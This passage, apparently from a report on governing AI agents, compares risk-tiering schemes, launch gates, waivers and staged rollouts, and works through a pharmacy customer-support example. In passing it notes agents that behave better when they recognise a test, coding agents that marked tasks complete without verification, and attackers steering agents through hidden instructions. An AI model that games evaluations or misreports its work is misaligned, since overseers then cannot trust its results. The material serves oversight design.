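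Liu and colleagues' own ratings show the same pattern as the invented scores. They rate seven typical kinds of agent, four as high risk, three as medium and none as low. Even a tool that suggests code as a programmer types is medium, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. An agent is low risk only if it scores 1 on all twelve dimensions, and a single 2 makes it medium. The average, which they keep to separate low from medium, therefore never changes the result.

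Liu and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. They also acknowledge that this strictness could discourage valuable tools, and mention the speech technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. In practice, if nearly every agent is in the top tier, the tier also no longer helps reviewers decide where to spend their time.

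### A two-way matrix

A matrix combines two factors after each has been rated separately. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate agents on two five-level scales. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person, and agency is what it can see and affect. At agency level 4, the agent makes changes that are easy to undo, such as a pending case note. At level 5, it makes changes that are hard to undo, such as payments or final submissions. Human approval affects only the autonomy rating, because a payment is just as hard to reverse whoever authorised it.

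Safin and Balta consider a powerful agent workable if a person triggers every step, and a highly autonomous one workable if it can only read. They consider an agent that is both powerful and highly autonomous the hardest to justify. But they offer this as a sketch for designers and set no cut-offs. Their agency levels also don't account for how sensitive the data is, so an agent that searches case law and one that searches prescriptions are both at level 3.

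For assigning tiers, it seems better to compare the worst effect an agent could have with the chance of its going wrong. The following matrix is a synthesis:

| Worst effect if nobody intervenes | Failure unlikely | Failure possible | Failure likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Low | Low | Low |
| Serious | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High |

The rater should judge the worst effect directly instead of copying the highest impact score. An email about lunch sent to the wrong colleague is irreversible but trivial, and under the review formula some irreversible errors do too little harm to justify a check. Disclosures count as effects too, so an agent that can only read may still belong in the bottom row. Autonomy and outside exposure mainly determine the column.

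The fridge agent is medium risk in the matrix because its possible effect is severe but its fixed procedure and isolation make failure unlikely. A pharmacy that finds this too lenient can change that one cell to high, whereas changing a weight in a sum would change every agent's score. The matrix still depends on a guess about likelihood, but a wrong guess can't put an agent with severe effects in the lowest tier. It is probably the best of the four methods for an organisation with many agents. An organisation with only two or three could set each agent's tier by its highest factor and accept some unnecessary controls.

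### How Dayos tiers its tickets

An organisation can also avoid overrating an agent's risk by assigning a tier to each of its tasks. Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, did this when it replaced its IT-support software with an agent that reads every internal request. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

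| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Proposes a fix, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
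| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

For the first tier, the agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits some of these records every two weeks. Dayos says it will reconsider some third-tier tasks as safeguards improve.

The company reports that replacing the old system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Its account does not include how often the agent put a ticket in the wrong tier, how often engineers rejected the agent's proposals or what the audits found. It also omits the scores and the rule for combining them.

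Some first-tier tasks seem riskier than their tier suggests. If an attacker persuades the agent to reset an executive's password, IT staff can reset it again, but they can't undo the attacker's reading of the executive's emails. An employee who is wrongly given access to payroll may copy the data days before the next audit. None of the three questions mentions data sensitivity, although a careful rater could include it under severity. "Access requests" in the first tier are also similar to "permission modifications" in the third, and the agent could confuse them when it sorts incoming tickets.

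Assigning a risk tier to each task would suit the pharmacy because the agent could answer delivery questions freely while a pharmacist approved every insulin cancellation. But if the agent uses the same credentials for every task, it can still read prescriptions while answering delivery questions. The pharmacy would need a narrower credential for delivery questions before it could treat them as low-risk.

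### One tier or a profile

Hsu and colleagues do without an overall score. Their proposed profile for each deployment starts with an autonomy tier:

- **T0:** the agent reads or suggests, and a person does the work.
- **T1:** it helps with single actions that a person starts.
- **T2:** it carries out tasks of several steps, and a person approves every material action.
- **T3:** it handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises.
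- **T4:** it acts within set limits without approval, and software blocks anything outside them.

Six modifiers accompany the tier without changing it. They are data authority (how sensitive the accessible data is), reversibility, impact on customers and markets, whether the agent's tools are fixed in advance or assembled as it runs, who is accountable for the system, and how many people it affects. The profile also sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading to creating other agents. It expresses the scope of a deployment $D$ as

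$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C),$$

where $T$ is the autonomy tier, $O$ the setting for which the agent is meant, $A^+$ and $A^-$ the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and $C$ the controls.

The pharmacy's agent would be at T3, because it issues small refunds by itself but must ask about insulin. Its profile would permit reading, drafting, refunds and cancellations, and prohibit changes to permissions. It would also record that the agent handles health data.

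Treating autonomy as a separate factor prevents a common mistake in ranking agents. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged only on its actions, an agent that reads without supervision is less dangerous than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Ranking the two by autonomy would reverse the order. The first agent may still be dangerous if it reads patients' records, and its data modifier accounts for that risk.

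The profile also preserves the reasons for a rating, which a single tier leaves out. Two agents in the same high tier may need different protection. One that could leak prescriptions needs limits on what it can send, while one that could spoil vaccines needs a temperature alarm.

Someone still has to decide which controls a profile calls for, and Hsu and colleagues leave that choice to the institution and its regulators. They also cite the bank BNY's report that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and no committee could weigh that many profiles one by one. A single tier is much better for sorting agents quickly and finding the right list of controls. It makes sense to keep the ratings behind the tier on file as well, so that reviewers can add controls for an agent's particular dangers. The profiles are still a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues name compiling them for real deployments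 as the next step.

### When raters disagree

Two people can follow the same rubric and reach different tiers. Direct evidence for agents is scarce, but *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small test of a related task. Two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 cases. They gave the same rating in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weight given to larger differences.

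A one-level disagreement between raters may be acceptable for a single control, but with three tiers it can be the difference between medium and high. If two raters had an independent 60% chance of agreeing on each of five factors, they would agree on all five about 8% of the time. They would agree on the tier more often, because many differences in factor scores don't change it. Under the highest-factor rule, though, a single 3 from one rater is enough to put an agent in the top tier.

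Published ratings can differ from what their own rubrics call for. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as carrying out purchases and payments, yet they score their typical transaction agent 1 for authority, which the rubric defines as read-only or advisory, and 1 for reversibility, which means fully reversible. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3 in the rubric, which would move the agent from medium to high. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may get different results.

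The two assessors of security controls disagreed mostly where documents described a practice but nothing they could inspect proved it. People rating agents should therefore work from an exported list of permissions instead of a design document. They should also score separately before comparing notes, since the second rater might otherwise copy the first. In ambiguous cases, the assessors settled on the lower strength rating for the control. The equivalent for a risk tier is to assign the higher tier until somebody finds better evidence.

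### The incentive to rate low

A team that wants to launch has a reason to rate its agent's risk too low, whereas honest disagreement should produce errors in both directions. Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare an agent's capabilities, risks and controls on a form, and that a central team validate and audit the answers. The audit is essential because the developers know the agent best but also lose the most time if it is assigned a high tier.

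Hsu and colleagues expect both institutions and vendors to favour generous ratings. Their main remedy is to classify agents by evidence. If approval logs show that reviewers accept almost everything by reflex, an agent that officially needs approval for each action counts as T3, regardless of its settings. An institution can also insert harmless but wrong proposals and measure how many its reviewers catch. A deployment with unspecified limits gets no tier, and its owner must fix it, suspend it or have someone senior accept the risk in writing. Hsu and colleagues leave the question of whether these measures are enough to be tested in pilots.

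The method of combining factors affects how tempting it is for a team to under-rate its agent. If the scores are summed, a team just above a cut-off needs to lower its total by only one point, and it can choose whichever factor is easiest to dispute. If the highest factor sets the tier, the team has to justify lowering every score of 3. But that rule also puts many agents in the top tier, which slows reviews and gives every team more reason to avoid that tier. The central team should look for clusters of agents just below a cut-off and re-rate a random sample of the low tier.

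At the pharmacy, the developers should supply the facts and someone else should choose the tier. The pharmacist who would have to call patients after a wrong cancellation is a good candidate, because she gains little from an early launch.

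## How a launch gate decides

Suppose the pharmacist puts the customer-support agent in the high tier. The pharmacy now knows which controls the agent needs, and a launch gate has to establish whether it has them. Published gates differ in their details, but a complete one has roughly seven steps:

1. The team declares what the agent is for, and someone else assigns its risk tier.
2. The tier and the deployment category determine what evidence the team must supply.
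3. Reviewers or software check the evidence.
4. Every launch-blocking control that is missing or fails its check becomes a blocking finding.
5. A named person decides whether the agent can launch.
6. If the team wants to launch despite a blocking finding, it has to ask for a waiver.
7. The organisation records the decision and the reasons for it.

### Scope and evidence

A declared scope is useful only if someone could tell when the agent had left it. "Customer support" is too vague. "Answers logged-in customers' questions about their own orders and refunds up to $200" is much better, because an email to a supplier would clearly fall outside it. The declaration should also name the exact version of the agent, since evidence about an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

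*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a launch gate implemented in software. Just before a version goes live, the gate fetches the signed evidence for it. The gate blocks the deployment if the evidence is missing, the signature is invalid or a log doesn't match the one the evidence cites. It runs outside the agent, so the agent can't approve itself.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence by strength. Documentation and code are the weakest, followed by the developer's own test runs, and then by either a published test suite that anyone can rerun or tests by the assessor. Tests by an independent third party are the strongest. For a convincing test that an agent resists hidden instructions, the paper requires at least 20 attack cases that the developer hasn't seen, each run at least five times without a single harmful action.

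The repeats matter because an agent may behave differently each time. In *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, Aurelius and Vitruvius therefore want statistical tests over many runs as well as ordinary pass/fail tests. An agent that fails a scenario one time in five still has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row, so five runs are probably too few for something like insulin cancellations.

### Blocking findings

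A pass rate is the simplest way to turn test results into a decision. The gate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tests and rejects one that passes fewer than 80%. If the pass rate falls in between, an authorised person must review the agent before it goes into production.

Gating on an overall score is quick, but it weights every test equally. If four of the pharmacy's 100 tests concern insulin and the agent fails only those four, it scores 96% and launches. A blocking finding for insulin would prevent the launch. The score-based gate also doesn't cover staging and development environments, so an agent like the one at PocketOS could start work without passing it.

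A blocking finding should be specific enough for the team to act on. *EIO-Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the record of a blocked release lists the three conditions that decided it: a proven critical breach, traced to the fifth turn of the conversation; a score of 49 against a minimum of 85; and eight findings of high severity or above. Another 11 contributing conditions did not affect the decision.

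The same record separates proven findings from unconfirmed ones, and the rule about severe findings could block the release only because one of the eight was proven. Requiring proof seems too lenient for a high-tier agent. A suspected leak of prescriptions should hold up the launch until someone confirms it or rules it out.

### Why missing evidence should count as failure

Counting missing evidence as a failure removes a team's incentive to skip a test it expects to go badly. It also puts the work on the developers, who can usually run a missing test far more easily than a reviewer can guess its result.

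Bousetouane's index keeps an agent's score below the release threshold until the team supplies enough evidence in every required area, such as compliance.

On GitHub, a site where developers store and test code, a required check marked as skipped counts as satisfied, so a launch could pass the gate even though its evidence was never checked. *Agentic process evidence* therefore requires the evidence check to fail instead of being marked as skipped.

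A gap may still have more to do with the review than with the agent. In 22 cases, Naik and colleagues' assessment could not rate an important safeguard, and each time the relevant material existed but the judges had not seen it. A gate should therefore record "failed" and "not shown" separately. Both stop the launch, but a failed safeguard needs repair, while one marked "not shown" may only require giving the judges the missing material.

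Teams will also want to mark some controls as not applicable, such as rollback for an agent that only reads data. Someone outside the team should confirm each exemption, or claiming one will become the easiest way to bypass the gate.

### Who should grant a waiver

A strict gate will sometimes stop a launch that would do more good than harm. For example, a hospital may need an agent during an outbreak before an independent tester is available. A waiver lets a named person accept the risk of launching without a required control.

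Whoever approves the launch should be accountable for any harm and should not belong to the team that built the agent. Aurelius and Vitruvius have the business owner, the manager responsible for the agent's work, sign off on production. They argue that developers who have to guess how much freedom an agent should have will choose the maximum, because it is easier to build. But the business owner usually wants the launch too. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) requires approval from both the deployment's owner and an accountable risk owner, which is safer. The risk owner should have the final say on waivers.

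AGORA, a database of AI policies, records an April 2025 White House memo on US federal agencies' use of AI as *Memo 25-21*. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must pause or stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the memo's minimum requirements, and must publish any waivers of those requirements with a justification. A company could report its waivers to its board, which would presumably make managers more reluctant to grant them.

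A waiver should name the missing control, the reason, the temporary safeguard and an expiry date. For example, a pharmacy that has not yet tested its rollback could have a pharmacist approve every cancellation for two weeks. Without an expiry date, the temporary safeguard is likely to become permanent or lapse unnoticed. If the same control needs a waiver at every launch, that control is advisory in practice, and the organisation should enforce or reclassify it.

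Some findings should not be open to waiver. Nobody at the pharmacy can waive health privacy law, and a manager can't treat a proven leak as just a risk to accept on patients' behalf.

### A gate made of documents

The World Economic Forum's version is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a document that authorises one deployment in one workflow. An agent that works in both customer support and purchasing therefore needs two. Each of the ACAP's seven sections has a completion test. The tests below are the ones that apply by launch.

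| Section | Complete when |
|---|---|
| A: Identity and scope | The organisation has approved the agent's mission, its limits, the triggers for escalation and a named owner |
| B: Operating context | The owner has accepted a description of the workflow, systems, classes of data and jurisdictions |
| C: Authority and consequential events | Every action is permitted, conditional or prohibited, and every consequential one has a checkpoint and an approver |
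| D: Controls and enforcement | The controls work in production, nobody can bypass them in normal operation, and the team has tested how to pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down |
| E: Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The agent meets the thresholds for its risk tier, in tests of the version that will launch |
| F: Monitoring, incidents and change log | Alerts are live, staff have practised escalation, and the log records the starting configuration |
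| G: Sign-offs and re-authorisation | The required people have signed, and the document sets review dates and triggers for a new approval |

The agent has to pass three phase gates. At the first, sections A to C must be complete, but D and E need only a design, so reviewers can reject a bad plan before anyone builds it. At the second, the controls must exist and the test results must meet the thresholds. A team that fails either gate returns to the earlier steps. The third gate applies for as long as the agent runs. If the agent's scope, authority, context or risk tier changes, the organisation has to authorise it again.

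The completion tests are the most useful part because several require staff to have done something. A pharmacy could describe its off switch well and still fail section D, because a description doesn't show that anyone has tried the switch. Section C also requires a register showing whether each consequential action is reversible and who must approve it. The pharmacy could copy most of this from its ratings of refunds and cancellations.

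However, the profile leaves the thresholds to each organisation, and a careless one could fill in all seven sections with thresholds that nearly any agent would meet. The Forum developed the profile from working groups, workshops and interviews, and presents it as an early contribution towards a standard. It is therefore a good guide to what practitioners consider necessary, but not evidence that agents approved this way cause less harm.

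### A gate made of scores

Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index, from July 2026, reduces the decision to a number. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 in four areas: evaluation $E$ (behaviour in tests), context $Q$ (the quality of its instructions, tools and background information), compliance $C$ and governance $G$. The raw score is a weighted geometric mean,

$$S_{raw} = \left(E^{w_E}\,Q^{w_Q}\,C^{w_C}\,G^{w_G}\right)^{1/(w_E+w_Q+w_C+w_G)}.$$

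By default the four weights $w$ are equal, so the score is the fourth root of the product. A geometric mean penalises one low score more than an ordinary average does, but high values for the other scores can still partly make up for it.

The blocking conditions come in at the second stage. An agent needs 65 to reach the review threshold and 85 to count as fully ready. If it has a blocking condition, such as a critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence, the index caps its score at 64:

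$$S = \min(S_{raw}, 64).$$

One of Bousetouane's test agents, a finance agent, scored 96, 72, 75 and 79:

$$(96 \times 72 \times 75 \times 79)^{1/4} = 40{,}953{,}600^{1/4} \approx 80.00.$$

This makes it "ready with caveats". With a blocking condition, its score would have been capped at 64 and it could not have launched. The software also reports the uncapped score, because a team that saw 64 for every new version couldn't tell whether the agent was improving.

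Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, which combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three models and two contexts, one poor and one good. For each configuration, 25 development turns determined the score. Another 10 turns with different traps determined whether the configuration passed, and eight of the 12 failed.

The paper reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failing configuration has a lower score than a randomly chosen passing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The eight failing and four passing configurations make 32 pairs. The index orders 31 correctly and ties on one, so its AUC is $31.5/32 \approx 0.98$.

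### Checking the index against its own table

The paper also reports AUCs for simpler predictors to show that the full index does better. Its table gives all the scores and outcomes, so anyone can recalculate the AUCs.

| Predictor | Reported AUC | Recalculated AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Geometric mean of evaluation and context | 0.94 | 1.00 |
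| Ordinary average of all four scores | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Index without the cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Index with the cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The evaluation score alone separates the configurations that passed from those that failed. All four that passed scored at least 96, and all eight that failed scored 52.04 or less. In this sample, the score predicted the outcomes better than the full index did, although the paper concludes that behaviour in tests is not enough to predict readiness.

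The cap of 64 never changed a result, because every blocked configuration already had a raw score below 57. The reported improvement in AUC from 0.97 to 0.98 may come from rounding. Before rounding, one failing configuration scores 80.002 and one passing configuration scores 79.997, so they are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.97. When both scores are rounded to 80.00, the configurations tie and the AUC is 0.98.

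That pair also shows how averaging can hide a low score in one area. The failing configuration, a healthcare agent with the weakest model, scored 52.04 for evaluation, but scores of 92 or 93 in the other areas gave it the same total as the finance agent, which scored 96 for evaluation. In a further 10,000 turns that Bousetouane designed to provoke failures, the weakest model failed 52% of the time even with a good context, while the middle model failed 0.5% of the time. The index includes insufficient capability for the risk tier among its blocking conditions, but that condition did not block the healthcare agent, whereas a minimum score for each area would have.

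The test has other weaknesses. Six of the eight failures were the configurations with a poor context, which all scored below 57, so only eight of the 32 pairs were hard to order. Each outcome depends on just 10 turns, and the same software produced both the scores and the outcomes. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, which are far behind today's best. Bousetouane is affiliated with the companies that develop the index.

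The case for blocking therefore still rests on the argument that high scores elsewhere shouldn't offset a serious defect, and not on this test.

### When a model judges the evidence

In Bousetouane's test, language models graded the agents' behaviour. Using a model as judge saves reviewers a lot of time, but the gate's decision then depends on whether the model grades the same behaviour consistently.

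Naik and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 30 public collections of Python code for agents. Their system, AgentStripes, gives one version of an agent a level from 0 to 7. Three judges, all Claude models, used a dossier of up to 90,000 characters of code and documentation to rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3. One capability was whether the agent limits how long a run can continue. Fixed rules then turned the median ratings into a level, and a low rating for certain safeguards capped the level regardless of the other ratings. Nobody ran the agents for these ratings, so no agent could get above level 2.

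The system gave 18 agents a definite level, 17 of them at level 1. It could not assign one to the other 12, mostly because the judges had not seen the files they needed.

When a new panel judged the same dossiers, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same (kappa 0.79). In a second comparison, on 22 of the agents, both the panel and most of the dossiers changed. Only 11 levels stayed the same, and agreement was no better than chance (kappa 0.09). The ratings remained fairly consistent, but the levels changed largely because different dossiers left out different files, and a missing rating for an important safeguard can lower a level.

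Judges given identical evidence also disagreed about whether some safeguards fell short. On a measure where 1 means they always agree about a shortfall, agreement was 0.82 for controls on consequential actions, but only 0.42 for keeping untrusted text apart from instructions and 0.25 for reporting failures.

An organisation that uses a model as judge should therefore fix in advance which files the judge receives, and let it request more. Otherwise a team could rearrange its files and resubmit until the agent passed. The organisation should also record every attempt for the same reason. Where judges often disagree, as they did about untrusted text, an attack test would be much better evidence than another reading of the code.

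The study also suggests that people designing a gate should focus more on the blocking rules than on the scoring weights, which affected the results far less. Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights and related settings 2,000 times, and no trial changed more than one of the 30 levels. Lowering the required rating for the main safeguards by one point changed 13 levels.

These results measure the judges' consistency, but consistent judges can still be wrong. All the judges came from one model family, no people rated the agents for comparison, and Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing results from the same sample. They also say they do not intend the levels to be used to decide whether to accept an agent for deployment.

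### Objections to gates

Critics can reasonably say that gates encourage box-ticking. *Relic and Gumi* (2026) describes a gate that blocks broad scientific claims about an AI system unless seven kinds of evidence are present. By the paper's own account, the gate checks the form of the evidence and whether it meets set thresholds, but not whether it is valid. AgentStripes had a similar problem. 20 of the 22 agents that met its basic requirements relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. When Naik and colleagues required evidence from code for nearly all the important safeguards, 12 of the 30 levels changed.

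The best response to box-ticking is to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. A reviewer can watch someone use the off switch, or rerun a random sample of the developer's tests. This doesn't eliminate box-ticking, but a team that has to demonstrate a control will probably find out whether it works.

A capable agent may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. The World Economic Forum wants testers to account for deceptive behaviour, and accepts that a sandbox cannot fully reproduce production. Such deception is a serious problem when testing the model, but much less so when testing the controls around it. For example, a refund tool with a $200 limit rejects larger refunds whether or not the model suspects a test. The launch-blocking list should therefore depend as little as possible on the agent's good behaviour.

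Delay is probably the most practical objection to a launch gate. Aurelius and Vitruvius observe that developers' enthusiasm for agents often exceeds the capacity to review them, which leads teams to run agents outside the managed platform. A slow gate can therefore leave an organisation less safe than a quick one with fewer checks.

Organisations can reduce the delay by requiring less evidence for low-risk agents. The Forum lets them choose how much detail the ACAP needs according to risk. It would exempt an employee's own experiment until the agent interacts with company systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions. Software can check much of the remaining evidence within minutes. A deadline for reviewers would also help, provided that a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. Organisations can make the gate hard to avoid by issuing production credentials only to agents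 that have passed. An employee could still paste prescriptions into a personal account.

### The pharmacy's gate

Suppose the pharmacy has added the missing log and tried the agent with a small group of customers. It now applies to launch the agent to everyone the following Monday.

| Step | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Answers logged-in customers about their own orders, drafts messages, refunds up to $200, cancels orders |
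| Category and tier | Production with regulated data, high tier |
| Required evidence | Repeated behaviour and attack tests, access log, audit records, approval rules, rollback test, off-switch test |
| Checks | Everything passes except the off switch, for which the file contains only the supplier's manual |
| Blocking finding | Nobody has tested the off switch |
| Decision | No launch |

The developers ask for a waiver, arguing that the switch is a standard feature that thousands of other companies use. The risk owner, here the chief pharmacist, refuses because the test would take an hour and the pharmacy would depend on the switch if its other controls failed.

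A member of staff has the agent cancel 12 test orders, then turns the agent off while the cancellations are waiting in an hour-long queue. The agent stops immediately, but the queue is part of a different system, which carries out all 12 cancellations over the next hour. If the orders had been real, staff would have believed they had stopped the problem while patients continued to lose their medicine.

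The finding in the record changes from "not shown" to "failed". The developers connect the switch to the queue on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the chief pharmacist watches them repeat the test with 12 new orders. This time none of the cancellations goes through. Before she signs, she has them rerun the rollback test, because the repair changed the software that handles cancellations.

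## Promotion, staged rollout and demotion

In a staged rollout, a small share of users or tasks gets a new version first, and the organisation widens access as results come in. This limits the harm done before anyone notices a problem. Once the chief pharmacist signs, the pharmacy could open the agent to every customer or start with one in twenty. If a full launch would produce 20 serious mistakes a day, as in the earlier example, and staff need two days to notice, the agent would make about 40 mistakes in that time, compared with about two in the smaller launch. The drawback is that the pharmacy also learns 20 times more slowly.

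### Four steps to full release

Promotion means moving an agent to a category with more authority. The following ladder is a synthesis that splits the move from prototype to full production into smaller steps.

| Step | What happens to the agent's work | What the step can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent works on real cases, but nobody receives its output and its tools change nothing | How customers respond to it |
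| Reviewed trial | A person checks every message and change before it takes effect | How it does without a reviewer |
| Limited release | It acts without routine approval for a small share of customers | Rare failures |
| General release | It does the same for everyone | |

A reviewed trial belongs to the beta category. Both kinds of release count as production and need production controls from the first customer. Shadow running is harder to categorize because the agent reads real prescriptions but changes nothing. The pharmacy should at least apply the beta requirements for logging and least privilege.

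*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and agents share. The protocol has three modes. In shadow mode, the software records the agent's output without delivering it. In trial mode, a person reviews every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy decides which results need review. The paper's sample policy sends every high-criticality task to a person, however confident the agent is.

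The protocol is most useful for the evidence it collects. It can record how often people agreed with, changed or rejected each agent's decisions, how often the agent declined to decide, and how many incidents and policy violations occurred. When a reviewer edits a draft, the record keeps the exact edit and the reason. An optional flag shows whether the reviewer reworded the agent's decision or replaced it. The prompt probably needs work if the pharmacist keeps softening the tone of refusals, but if she keeps turning refusals into refunds, the agent isn't ready for promotion.

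Shahid and colleagues also sketch a rule for promotion. The agent must have completed a minimum number of tasks with no critical incidents or policy violations. Its rates of overrides and rejections must stay below set maximums, and the right people must sign off. The share of cases it declines must fall within an expected range, which is sensible because an agent that never declines is probably guessing. The protocol is still a draft, and it leaves every number to the organisation.

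A low override rate can also mean that reviewers approve drafts without reading them, which the protocol can't prevent. Planting errors, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, would help show whether reviewers are reading the drafts.

The count of completed tasks needs checking too. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) studied 45 coding-agent sessions. They estimate that 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 186 of them with no proof between the edit and the claim. Much of that work may have been fine, but a promotion record shouldn't count a task as a success on the agent's word alone.

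### One engineer's account of promotion

One engineer has described the promotion process for Genie, a multi-agent system. Each agent's code declares its stage. If the developer omits the stage, the software treats the agent as a prototype and blocks customer traffic to it.

This default protects against a developer who forgets to declare a stage, but not against one who declares "production" before the agent qualifies. Promotion to production is therefore made through a proposed code change with a ten-item checklist. The checklist requires a declared stage and risk level, unit tests, an integration test and a pass on a suite of attacks. It also requires a fallback, a drill confirming that the fallback works, an audit record for every output, an entry in the company's inventory of AI systems and the risk team's signature. The agent's author, another engineer and someone from the risk team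 must all agree to the promotion.

The author will nearly always vote yes, so the process effectively has two independent reviewers. More seriously, the checklist doesn't cover how the agent performed with real users. CHAP's records could provide that information.

The engineer has seen similar schemes at other teams collapse within a quarter. Developers promoted their own agents, reviewers approved them without checking, and failing agents stayed in production because people expected them to be fixed soon. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the incentives that affect risk tiers.

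### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good once $n$ reaches a few dozen.

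| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A trial of 300 runs without a failure is compatible with 100 failures in the first 10,000 uses. The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show that.

One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the team would need roughly 470 runs in total to get back to 1%. It can't discard the failed trial and start again, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing a 300-run trial without a failure, and about an even chance of doing so at least once in 14 trials. If the team repairs the fault, it has a new version and can begin a new count.

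### Why real trials prove less

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. Real trials usually fall short on both counts.

Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated ten times. An agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats add little. If $m$ is the number of repeats and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the trial is worth roughly

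$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, they are worth 30 and the bound is about 10%. A team that has seen no failures can't estimate the correlation between failures from its own results, so it should prefer new scenarios to repeats.

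Beta users often give the agent easier tasks than the public does. Suppose the agent fails only on handwritten scans, and on 10% of those. Volunteers mostly upload neat files, so only 1% of their tasks involve handwriting, compared with 20% in production. The failure rate is then 0.1% in the beta, and there is a 74% chance that 300 beta runs will produce no failures. In production the rate is 2%, or 200 failures in 10,000 uses, which is twice the bound the trial seemed to establish. The pharmacy can reduce this problem by choosing customers for the limited release at random instead of asking for volunteers.

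Attackers pose a greater risk than ordinary users because they look for inputs that make the agent fail. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. No number of clean runs on ordinary inputs bounds this risk.

The organisation therefore needs limits as well as trials to guard against rare irreversible errors. A cap on daily refunds works even if the estimated failure rate is badly wrong. So does requiring a pharmacist to approve insulin cancellations, provided she reads each one before approving it.

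### Promotion thresholds in an agent registry

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, do set numbers. Their scheme uses a registry, a catalogue of a company's agents, to control promotion. An agent starts as a draft and becomes "approved" if it meets all of these thresholds:

- Faithfulness to its sources of at least 0.80
- Correctness of at least 0.90
- Accuracy in using tools of at least 0.90
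- Helpfulness above 0.70
- Answers within 15 seconds
- Harm in fewer than 5% of cases

To become "published", which means serving real users, it must keep passing for an unspecified number of rounds and get a person's approval.

Kang and Wang tried this with six human-resources agents and invented data. The initial check used five prompts per agent. By the exact formula, five clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, and about 60 clean runs are needed to show that the rate of harm is below 5%. The results table marks one agent as having passed with a correctness score of 0.80, although the threshold was 0.90.

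A broader test revealed a problem that the five prompts had missed. Agents based on the model Nova Pro scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but only 0.22 in longer conversations, so they did not advance to "published". Kang and Wang present the work as a check that the architecture functions, and it is a reasonable check.

Larger tests wouldn't cost much. At their prices for the strongest agent, 30,000 test runs would cost about $3,400, including the model that grades the answers. Writing thousands of varied, realistic cases would be harder.

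### Whether one threshold can cover every action

The thresholds apply to the agent as a whole. That may be enough for agents that answer questions about leave and payroll, but it doesn't work when some of an agent's mistakes are much more serious than others.

Let $L$ be the loss from one error and $b$ the average loss per action that the organisation will accept. The highest acceptable failure rate is $b/L$, and it takes about $3L/b$ error-free runs to show that the agent meets it. The table uses invented losses and an acceptable average loss of $1 per action.

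| Error | Loss | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled order that staff reinstate in time | $20 | 5% | 60 |
| Wrong refund that nobody recovers | $200 | 0.5% | 600 |
| Cancelled order that nobody notices | $2,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Cancelled insulin that leads to a death | $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

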